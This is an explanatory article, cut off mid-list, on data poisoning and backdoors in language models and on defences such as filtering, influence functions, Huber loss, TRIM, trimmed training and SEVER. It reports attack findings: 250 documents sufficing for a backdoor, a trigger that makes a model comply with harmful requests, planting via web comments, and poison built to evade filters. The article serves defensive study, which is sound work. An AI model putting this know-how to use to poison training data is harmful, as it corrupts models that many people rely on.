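# Training methods that limit the effect of poisoned data, and when a poisoned model must be retrained

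## Data poisoning and the points at which a defender can act

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds or alters samples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to break into a system, because developers of large language models collect most of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The model learns the corrupted behavior during training, so everyone who uses the model is exposed to it.

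A developer can try to keep poisoned samples out of the training data. If that fails, some training methods can keep a few corrupted samples from changing the model much, and the developer can repair or retrain the model once someone discovers the damage. Both of these defences depend on how training samples affect the model's behaviour.

### From training samples to behaviour

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of adjustable numbers, its parameters; a large language model has billions of them. Training starts from the loss, a formula that measures how far the model's output lies from the output that a training sample calls for. Calculus then supplies the gradient: a list with one number for each parameter, which gives the change in the loss if that parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.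 In practice the training program takes samples in batches and averages their gradients, so one step has the form

θ_new = θ_old − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here θ is the parameters, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and g₁ to g_B are the gradients of the B samples in the batch. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. A poisoned sample's gradient enters the formula in the same way as a clean sample's, because the formula has no term for where a sample came from.

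Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a body of text. Post-training then consists of supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, preference training on people's judgements of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever answers or actions score well. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, counts all these stages as possible entry points for poisoned data. Pretraining text is vast and only partly curated. Fine-tuning and preference datasets are much smaller, and an attacker who can reach them, for instance through the people who write or rate the answers, can target an attack more precisely.

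### What attackers aim at

The field's vocabulary predates today's language models. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) separated attacks that involve only the training data from attacks that also need something in the model's input after training.

Some training-only attacks lower a model's overall accuracy. One early example made a spam filter give legitimate mail higher spam scores. Other training-only attacks leave general performance unchanged and alter the model's output on inputs that the attacker has chosen, such as one person's pronunciation of one digit in a speech recogniser. Victims of these attacks get the wrong result even though their inputs are ordinary.

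A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a visual pattern, or a circumstance that the text describes. Hershkovitz gives the example of a security camera that classes anything bearing a certain small sticker as a safe object but otherwise works normally.

Attacks also differ in how visible the corruption is to someone inspecting the data. In a classification dataset, where every sample has a label, the simplest poison is a sample with the wrong label, such as a photograph of a cat marked "dog", which a patient inspector can find. In clean-label poison, the label is correct and the sample looks ordinary. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines a sample as clean-label if a person would have given it the same label. The review adds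 that this definition is harder to apply to language than to images, because a change as small as the word "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Why a poisoned model passes ordinary tests

Two measures describe the result of an attack. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended:

attack success rate = successful attacks / triggered or targeted inputs tested

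An attack on generated text may succeed only partly, so Fendley and colleagues allow each input a score between 0 and 1 and average the scores. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unattacked inputs. For tasks such as summarising, where "accuracy" has no obvious meaning, researchers use a measure of quality that suits the task.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, and raising one barely lowers the other. A developer's test set consists of ordinary inputs, and if none of them contains the trigger, the test measures only clean accuracy.

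In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all those without it. It also refused 93% of requests that included a similar-looking but incorrect trigger, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would have seen little sign of the backdoor. The team also tested a poisoned version of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, on eight standard benchmarks, and every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

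### How many samples an attack needs

Until recently, researchers described an attacker's power as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models looked fairly safe because developers train them on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which is a lot to plant unnoticed.

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the sizes of the model and the dataset. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, which separates the effect of more data from the effect of a larger model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through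 each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was simple: the model should produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, and their share of the training data was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

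| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Large amounts of clean text probably fail to cancel the effect of the poison partly because the trigger occurs almost only in the poisoned documents. The gradients of clean samples therefore contain little that would push against the planted response, although further clean training does weaken it somewhat. In a side experiment with Pythia, the team planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, and varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples seen, but the attack needed more samples in total when many of them were in the same batch. The team suspects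 that the number of successive updates containing poison also matters.

Fine-tuning gave a similar picture. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the attack success rate. The curve that the team fitted to these runs was

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples. By this curve, a hundredfold increase in data obliges the attacker to add only about three samples. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well within the range tested, so the exact form deserves little weight. The flatness is the robust part.

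The number 250 is less robust. It was measured for one easily learned behaviour, in models of at most 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor that made a software agent sabotage one particular kind of task would need far more samples. They also did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and the German-switching backdoor in Pythia almost vanished in a small simulation of it. So 250 documents were enough for a simple attack on a model before post-training. The figure is still a good example for arithmetic because the dose and the dataset size are both known. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, in a corpus of 260 billion.

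An outsider seems able to get a few hundred planted documents into a training corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages and followed it through an open data-preparation pipeline. They estimated that a crawled page had about a 0.13% chance of accepting such text and carrying it into the final corpus. Across the whole crawl, that would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes. Text in automated advertisements did not reach the corpus. The estimate is based on one pipeline and no live attempts, and commercial developers may filter differently.

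### Three places to intervene

Hershkovitz divides defences by where they act. Data-centric defences control which data may enter training. They include records of each item's origin and handling, cryptographic signatures that reveal later tampering, and filters that remove suspicious samples. Algorithm-centric defences are designed on the assumption that some poison has got in, and they limit how far it can move the model. They include robust losses, voting among several models, and other changes to the training procedure. Model-centric defences try to repair a model that has already learned from poison. They matter because, as Hershkovitz puts it, the influence of ingested poison becomes entangled with the model's parameters.

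Other surveys divide defences in nearly the same way. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts poisoning defences into those that act before, during and after training. Hershkovitz later treats detection as a separate layer, since a defender can look for poison in both the data and the trained model.

Keeping poison out of the training data is the most attractive of these options, and he calls it the most effective point of intervention. Simple filters are easy to run and catch crude attacks. Most flag statistical oddities, such as samples far from any cluster or samples whose label differs from those of their nearest neighbours. Clean-label poison is designed to look ordinary, so it has few oddities for these filters to detect. A stricter setting catches more poison but also discards rare but legitimate data.

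In the running case, a filter's usefulness depends heavily on its catch rate. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus would hold about 155 million of them. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents. It would flag 225 of the 250 poisoned documents along with about 1.5 million clean ones. Only about one flagged document in 7,000 would be poisoned, far too few for people to find by reading. The developer could discard everything flagged without reading it, leaving 25 poisoned documents, well short of the 100 that failed in the experiment. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 2,500 documents and still have 250 left, and the developer cannot measure the catch rate against poison that nobody has yet seen.

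The filters that developers already run for other purposes do not fill the gap either. Graf and colleagues point out that these filters score whole documents for quality and were not built to recognise attacks. In their simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference they judged not significant. When a language model rewrote the text before training, only about 1% of the gibberish samples survived, but fluent false claims survived in 65% of cases, presumably because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim. Souly and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which a model learned set responses to particular prompts although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in its training data, so a filter that searches for the harmful text would have nothing to match.

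Provenance records avoid the guessing, but a signature proves only that a document has not changed since someone signed it. A dishonest source can sign a poisoned document, and the document will enter the training data with a valid signature. Inspecting the finished model is not dependable either. Hershkovitz reports that many of the best detectors do only marginally better than chance when poison makes up less than 1% of the data. In the running case, the share is several thousand times smaller than 1%.

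## What it means for a model to be sensitive to one training sample

Because filters and detectors miss some poison, a developer also wants a training procedure whose result hardly changes when a few samples are bad. Sensitivity is how much the trained model changes when a given number of its training samples are changed. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give very different results for the same model.

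For example, suppose a model summarises ten measurements as a single number, and all ten measurements equal 10. The mean is 10. The median, which for ten values is the point halfway between the two middle ones in sorted order, is also 10. If someone changes one measurement to 1000, the mean rises to (9 × 10 + 1000) / 10 = 109, while the median stays at 10.

### Leaving one sample out

The leave-one-out effect of a sample is how the trained model changes when that sample is left out of the training data. In the altered list, leaving out the 1000 brings the mean from 109 back to 10, an effect of −99, and doesn't change the median. Changes to a neural network's billions of parameters are hard to interpret, so researchers usually compare how models trained with and without the sample perform on a test input.

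This takes a lot of computation. Each sample needs more than one retraining of its own, because training involves random choices and two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimates that a dataset of 50,000 samples would need millions of training runs to keep the typical error in each estimated change of accuracy below 0.1.

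### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took from robust statistics a way to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Their method calculates how the best parameters would shift if one sample counted very slightly more or less in the training loss, and then extrapolates to removing the sample altogether. For a training sample z, a test input z_test and a dataset of n samples, the estimate is

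change in test loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Each factor has a plain meaning, and the formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training sample's loss at the trained parameters. It gives the direction and strength of the sample's pull on the model. A sample that the model fits badly has a large gradient, so outliers can have a lot of influence.
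- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives the curvature of the average training loss in every direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns a pull into a movement. Where the loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would hurt many other samples, and the same pull moves them only a little. Where the loss is nearly flat, the same pull moves them a long way. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.
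- ∇L(z_test) converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the test input.
- 1/n is the weight of one sample in the average.

If the result is positive, removing the sample would raise the test loss, so the sample was helping.

The formula also applies to the altered list. The mean is the number θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)² over the values x. At θ = 109, the gradient for the value 1000 is 109 − 1000 = −891, and the Hessian is 1. The estimated shift in the mean after removing that value is therefore −891/10 = −89.1, while the true shift is −99. The formula underestimates the shift because it extrapolates from a tiny change in weight, and removing one value in ten is a much larger change.

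Leaving the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, out of the formula can make harmful training samples look helpful. When Koh and Liang left it out for a simple classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them actually hurt.

### The worst case over k samples

An attacker is not limited to samples that are already in the dataset. The measure that matches an attacker's freedom is the largest change that any k altered samples could cause:

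Δ_k = max ‖θ(S′) − θ(S)‖, over all datasets S′ that differ from S in at most k samples

Here θ(S) is the model trained on dataset S, and the double bars are the distance between two models. For the mean, Δ₁ is already unlimited. Changing one of the ten values to a million instead of 1000 moves the mean to 100,009. The median of ten 10s stays at 10 until five of them change. If those five become 1000, it jumps to 505.

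The breakdown point is the smallest share of the samples that an attacker must replace to move the result as far as they like. For the mean of n values, it is 1/n, which approaches zero as the dataset grows. For the median, it is about one half. An attacker who replaces a smaller share can still shift the median, but only within the range of the honest values.

An average-case measure can miss this sensitivity. In the original list of ten 10s, leaving out any one value has no effect, because the mean of nine 10s is still 10. The mean therefore looks safe by that measure. The same gap between average-case and worst-case sensitivity exists for neural networks. Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an algorithm that fits every training label has no useful worst-case limit on its sensitivity, though it may still be stable on average.

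Measuring the effect of one sample at a time also fails to detect poison that works as a group. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Deleting any one of them would leave 249, almost certainly enough for the backdoor to work, so each document's leave-one-out effect must be close to zero even though the documents together cause the behaviour.

Averaging over test inputs hides targeted attacks in a similar way. If an attack flips one prediction in a test set of 10,000, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points.

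### Outliers, memorised samples and random noise

An outlier is a sample that lies far from the others, whereas a model's sensitivity to a sample also depends on how the model learns. The value 1000 is equally extreme whether one computes the mean or the median, but it can move the mean much more. A sample can also have a large effect without looking odd. The training 7s that hurt Koh and Liang's classifier were correctly labeled, and clean-label poison also relies on ordinary-looking samples having a large effect.

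Memorisation has a narrower definition. Feldman defines the memorisation of a training sample with input x and label y as

mem = P(model predicts y for x, trained with the sample) − P(model predicts y for x, trained without it)

where the probabilities are over the random choices in training. The value is high when the model gets a sample right only because it saw that sample. This is a leave-one-out effect, but the test input is the training sample itself. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, distinguishes this self-influence from a sample's influence on other inputs. A model can memorise a mislabelled photograph without getting any other photograph wrong. Conversely, a poisoned document can have a low memorisation score because 249 similar documents teach the same response.

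Tolerance of random noise is also different from insensitivity to one sample. If a careless annotator flips labels at random, the errors have no consistent direction and largely cancel given enough data. An attacker would put all the errors in one place, so they would not cancel in this way. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates a well-known result that many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under random label flips, as long as the flip rate stays clearly below one half.

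### A limit on learning from malicious data

How much deliberate corruption can any learner withstand? Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, gave a classic answer. In their setting, a learner has to find a rule that separates positive examples from negative ones. Each example it receives is genuine with probability 1 − η, and otherwise it is whatever an all-knowing adversary chooses. The learner has to get its error below ε on both positives and negatives, whatever the distribution of the examples. Kearns and Li proved that this is possible only if

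η < ε / (1 + ε)

An error below 10% is possible only if the adversary controls less than 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, of the examples. For an error below 1%, the limit is about 0.99%. Neither more data nor more computing power raises these limits.

The proof constructs two situations in which the learner receives exactly the same data. Suppose a mail filter is trained in one of two offices, where 90% of legitimate mail is personal letters. In the first office, the other 10% is invoices, and newsletters are spam. In the second, the other 10% is newsletters, and invoices are spam. The adversary replaces one legitimate example in eleven with a newsletter marked legitimate in the first office, and with an invoice marked legitimate in the second. In both cases, the mail marked legitimate is then 9/11 letters, 1/11 invoices and 1/11 newsletters. The adversary also alters the spam so that it looks the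 same in both offices. The learner can only guess which office it is in, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of the legitimate mail.

Later accounts differ on the constant. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the original bound, while *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 16.7% for an error of 10%. In both versions, the tolerable corruption shrinks roughly in proportion to the error one accepts. Kearns and Li also showed that, with a large enough sample, a rule that disagrees with nearly as few examples as possible will meet the target if η is below ε/4, although finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

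The bound gives little assurance about backdoors, even when the poisoned share of the data is far below the limit for any ordinary target accuracy, as it was in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Kearns and Li measure error on naturally occurring examples, and a trigger almost never occurs naturally, so a model could be wrong on every triggered input and still meet a very strict target for ε.

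### What a learner loses by ignoring single documents

A model must be somewhat sensitive to its training data to learn from it, so the median's stability does not mean that a developer should make sensitivity as low as possible. A model with no sensitivity would be the same whatever data it was trained on.

A milder version of the problem arises with rare facts. A training corpus might contain one document that correctly gives the year a small village built its bridge, and another, written by an attacker, that gives a made-up year for a different village's bridge. Nothing else in the corpus mentions either bridge. The text alone gives no reason to treat the two documents differently, so a learner that ignores claims with a single source will learn neither date, and one that accepts them will learn the false date along with the true one.

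Feldman proved a theorem about this kind of case. He models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few are common, but a long tail are so rare that a dataset of n samples may contain only one example of each. He calls a subpopulation "atypical" if its frequency is around 1/n. It will probably appear again in future inputs, so learning its single example is worthwhile. An "outlier" subpopulation is much rarer, and learning its example brings almost no benefit. Because a learner can't distinguish the two from a single example, it has to memorise outliers too in order to do well on the atypical subpopulations.

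The theorem puts a price on not doing so. In its simplest form,

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the data. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 samples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning that the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is at least about 0.47/n. A learner that does not fit these samples ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible learner, which itself makes errors about 15% of the time if there are ten equally common classes.

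Feldman's result extends to wrong labels, provided that the observed label is still the most likely one to be correct. A poisoned sample about a rare subject exploits this assumption. If the subject is common, other samples reveal the right answer, and memorising the poisoned one is unnecessary or harmful. The theory therefore gives no reason for a model to follow one false document over a thousand true ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far such idealised settings carry over to typical datasets.

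Feldman and Zhang looked for the effect in real image classifiers. To avoid retraining once per image, they trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models that had seen a given image with those that had not. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Some of these images were plain mistakes, but removing the whole group lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random.

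In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on one particular test image. When they removed the training images in those pairs and retrained 100 times, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Nearly all of the overall loss came from those 888 images. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates because of how people had collected the images, but more than 80% of the influences were weaker than is typical of duplicates.

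Lower sensitivity therefore reduces accuracy, mostly on rare cases. Differential privacy is a proven limit on how much one record can change the probability of any outcome of training. Goldblum and colleagues note that it gives some resistance to poison, but Feldman cites an early model trained with it that read 82.7% of photographed house numbers correctly, compared with 92.8% for its ordinary counterpart.

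### How reliable influence estimates are for large networks

The Feldman and Zhang procedure takes too much compute to run on a large language model, so researchers use influence functions and related methods, a field known as training-data attribution. The derivation of the influence function formula assumes that the training loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither assumption holds for a neural network.

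*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the estimates with the results of retraining. They matched well for logistic regression, a simple model that satisfies the assumptions, and poorly for neural networks. Most of the mismatch came from three sources. First, the formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model, while retraining starts afresh and may end with different parameters. Second, practical versions of the formula add a term that keeps the parameters close to their original values. Third, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from additional training. The paper concluded that the estimates instead predict fairly accurately how the model would change if one removed the sample's effect while keeping the model's other predictions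 nearly the same. This is useful for finding mislabelled data, but it isn't what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to retrain.

Shortcuts can make influence estimates less accurate. Van, Carey and Wu (2023) write in *HINT* that influence is commonly computed from only the top layers of a network, because this takes much less computation. Feldman and Zhang tried a similar shortcut, retraining only the last layer. This was 720 times faster than the full procedure, but it found 38 memorised images in CIFAR-100 instead of 18,099.

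Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far on language models in *Under the Influence*. They removed every training sentence they could find with a particular grammatical pattern or support for a particular fact, and retrained the model to check that it no longer had the corresponding ability. They then tested whether influence scores for the original model identified the removed sentences. The models were of the older GPT-2 type, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

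| What the model had learned | Best share of top-ten sentences with the target property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to the right person | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

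Many of the misses were still relevant, because a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The scores' weakness on facts matters more for poisoning. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. A method that leaves out the Hessian was consistently the weakest. But BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found the "himself" sentences perfectly, which no influence method did. The scores in the table depend on comparing a correct sentence with a known incorrect one, and for some patterns the method did much worse without that comparison. The team ran each experiment only once on fairly small models, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

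There is less evidence from larger models, and it is no more reassuring. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ruis and others on models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked only 30–55% of the time. Better checks are scarce because repeated retraining takes too much compute, according to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026), so researchers also judge attribution methods by how well they perform on related tasks. Those tests give conflicting results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture,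 and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) propose training the model slightly towards and away from one of its own outputs and seeing which training samples' losses change. They report better results than earlier methods, but still call finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem".

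It is therefore reasonable to inspect a document with a high influence score, but a low score does not show that a document is harmless. The calculation also needs a test input, and a defender who has not yet discovered the trigger cannot supply one that contains it.

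## Robust losses and trimmed training

Robust losses and trimmed training do not require the developer to know the trigger. Both assume that poisoned samples fit the rest of the data badly, so a model trained mostly on clean data makes large errors on them. A robust loss limits the influence of samples with large errors, while trimmed training leaves them out. The assumption holds for crude poison, but an attacker who knows about the defence can choose poison that fits the data better.

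### The Huber loss

The simplest case is regression, in which a model predicts a number such as a price. The residual r is the prediction minus the true value. Ordinary regression minimises half the squared residual, ½r², whose gradient with respect to the prediction is r, so a sample pulls on the model in proportion to its error. In 1964, the statistician Peter Huber proposed a loss that stops this growth at a threshold δ:

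L(r) = ½ r² if |r| ≤ δ

L(r) = δ · (|r| − ½ δ) if |r| > δ

The gradient of the Huber loss equals the residual r up to the threshold δ and stays at δ (or −δ for negative residuals) beyond it. With δ = 1, a sample with a residual of 100 has a gradient of 1 instead of 100. For the list of nine 10s and one 1000, the mean is 109, but the Huber estimate is about 10.11. Changing the 1000 to a million leaves the Huber estimate the same.

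Below its threshold, the Huber loss equals half the squared error. With a threshold of 1, a hundred poisoned samples with residuals of 0.9 contribute a total gradient of 90, while a single extreme outlier contributes 1. In a linear model, a sample's gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, multiplied by the sample's input values. The Huber loss limits only the derivative, so a sample with large input values can still have a large gradient.

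In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues tested the Huber loss against poison that resembled ordinary records. They used 1,400 records from each of three datasets, which covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates, and house prices. Poison made up 4% to 20% of the training data. At 20%, one of the warfarin models changed its predicted dose by 139% or more for half the patients. On house prices, the attack raised the mean squared error of ridge regression, a standard linear model, to about 60 times its clean value. Switching to the Huber loss made the error another 3.3 times larger.

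### Trimmed training

If a developer knew which samples were poisoned, they could fit the right model. If they knew the right model, they could find most of the harmful poison from its residuals. They know neither, so TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues propose, alternates between the two problems:

1. Estimate the number p of poisoned samples among the N training samples, and fit the model to N − p samples chosen at random.
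2. Calculate the residual of every sample under this model, including the samples left out.
3. Keep the N − p samples with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept samples stops falling.

Suppose TRIM has to drop one value from the list of nine 10s and one 1000, and its random starting subset includes the 1000. The first estimate is (8 × 10 + 1000) / 9 = 120. The 10s have residuals of 110 and the 1000 has a residual of 880, so the next round drops the 1000 and the estimate becomes 10.

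TRIM always stops, but it can stop at a fit that doesn't have the lowest loss. With six clean 10s, four poisoned 1000s and a correct estimate of the number poisoned, the random start might contain all four 1000s and two of the 10s. The first fit is then 670. The 1000s are 330 away from it and the 10s are 660 away, so TRIM keeps the same six values and stops at 670. Keeping the six 10s would have given a loss of zero.

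Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee for the best possible choice of samples. Let n be the number of clean samples and α the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. If α is below 1, there are at least (1 − α)n clean samples on which

error of the trimmed model ≤ error of the clean model / (1 − α)

The proof is short when the loss has no penalty terms, which some models add. The n clean samples are one possible choice, so the best choice has a total loss no higher than theirs. At most αn of the chosen samples are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean, and the loss on those clean samples is at most the total. With one poisoned sample for every five clean ones, the error on the chosen clean samples can rise by a factor of at most 1.25. The bound does not cover the other clean samples, up to αn of them, and it does not apply when TRIM stops at a worse choice, as it did at 670.

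In the experiments, models trained with TRIM had errors at most 1% higher than those of the clean models. On house prices, TRIM reduced one model's error to 6.4% below the clean model's, so trimming ordinary data can also help.

However, the developer has to supply the number of poisoned samples, which an attacker will not reveal. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with estimates between 0% and 10% and found that its effectiveness depended heavily on the estimate being accurate. Test error rose both when the estimate was too low, which left poisoned samples in the data, and when it was too high, which removed clean samples and sometimes structure the model needed.

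### Trimming in neural networks

A large neural network can eventually fit almost any training sample, including a mislabelled one, so its final losses may not separate clean from poisoned data. But in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) found that in four kinds of corrupted dataset, the network was more accurate on clean samples than on bad ones during the first passes through the data.

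Their method keeps the samples with the lowest current loss, trains a new network on them and repeats. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with some labels wrong, they stopped the first four rounds early, before the network could fit the bad labels, and then ran four full rounds. In each round they kept a share of the data five percentage points below the true clean share, to imitate a developer whose estimate of that share is slightly wrong.

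| Labels in the training data | Accuracy, all samples | Accuracy, trimmed training | Accuracy, clean samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% correct, errors follow a fixed pattern | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| 90% correct, errors follow a fixed pattern | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 50% correct, random errors | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 90% correct, random errors | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

Trimming recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not all. An accurate estimate of how much data to keep mattered more when more labels were wrong. On a small set of handwritten digits with 30% correct labels, accuracy was 84.5% when the kept share was five points too low and 68.0% when it was fifteen points too low. With 90% correct labels, the same change lowered accuracy by only about two points. Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing the share by checking accuracy on held-out data. This should work for wrong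 labels, but held-out data without the trigger would not reveal a backdoor.

They also tested trimming against backdoors, using a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images in which 250 carried a small mark and the wrong label. Trimming dropped 2% of the data, or 1,000 images, at least 750 of which were clean. Across four poisoned datasets, it cut the attack success rate from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3% and changed clean accuracy by about half a percentage point at most. Without the early stopping, the defence performed poorly.

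The wrong labels probably helped, since a network that has begun to recognise birds will have a high loss on a bird labelled "horse". Other defences identify backdoor samples by how unusually fast their loss falls, so poisoned samples don't always have a high early loss.

### Attackers who plan for the filter

An attacker who knows the rule for removing samples can choose poison that passes it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) presents a method that either establishes that a linear classifier protected by an outlier filter is robust to such attacks or produces an attack that shows it is not.

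A guarantee of this kind can rest on a short argument. Suppose the filter removes every sample outside some boundary, for example all samples too far from the centre of their class. The attacker then has to place all the poison inside the boundary. If ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, the model trained on the mixture satisfies

its loss on clean data ≤ min over θ of [clean loss of θ + ε · worst loss of θ on any sample inside the boundary]

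This holds because training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the mixture, so no other model θ can have a lower total. The attacker can raise θ's total by at most ε times the largest loss θ can have on a sample inside the boundary. If some θ has a clean loss of 0.10 and a loss of at most 2 on any sample inside the boundary, then 3% poison cannot raise the trained model's clean loss above 0.10 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16.

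The argument depends on training finding the minimum, which is realistic for linear classifiers but not for neural networks. There must also be enough data for the training loss to predict the loss on new inputs, and the clean samples removed by the filter must have little effect on the model. The boundary must also stay fixed, but the poison can move it if the developer calculates the class centres from poisoned data.

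In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) point out that the filter in this analysis fails easily when the data has many dimensions. Suppose clean samples vary by about 1 in each of 5,000 independent features. A typical sample then lies about √5000, or 71, from the centre, so the filter's boundary has to be at least that far out. A poisoned sample can therefore lie 71 from the centre along a single feature and still pass the filter, even though clean samples vary by only about 1 on that feature.

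*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that attackers who plan for common outlier filters can get past them. The paper also found that coordinated poison often has a lower loss than the real data once the model has trained on both. In that case, trimming by loss would remove clean samples first and give the poison more weight.

Diakonikolas and colleagues reproduced the problem with the same attack algorithm. On synthetic data, 1.5% poison raised a classifier's error from 5.8% with clean training data to more than 30%, even though the defence removed the samples with the highest loss.

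### Looking for a shared direction

SEVER, the method that Diakonikolas and colleagues propose, examines gradients instead of losses. To move a model far, poisoned samples need gradients that are large and point in a consistent direction. SEVER looks for that combination:

1. Train the model on all the remaining samples.
2. Calculate each sample's gradient gᵢ at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
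3. Find the direction v along which these differences vary most.
4. Give each sample the score ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)², which is large if its gradient lies far out along v.
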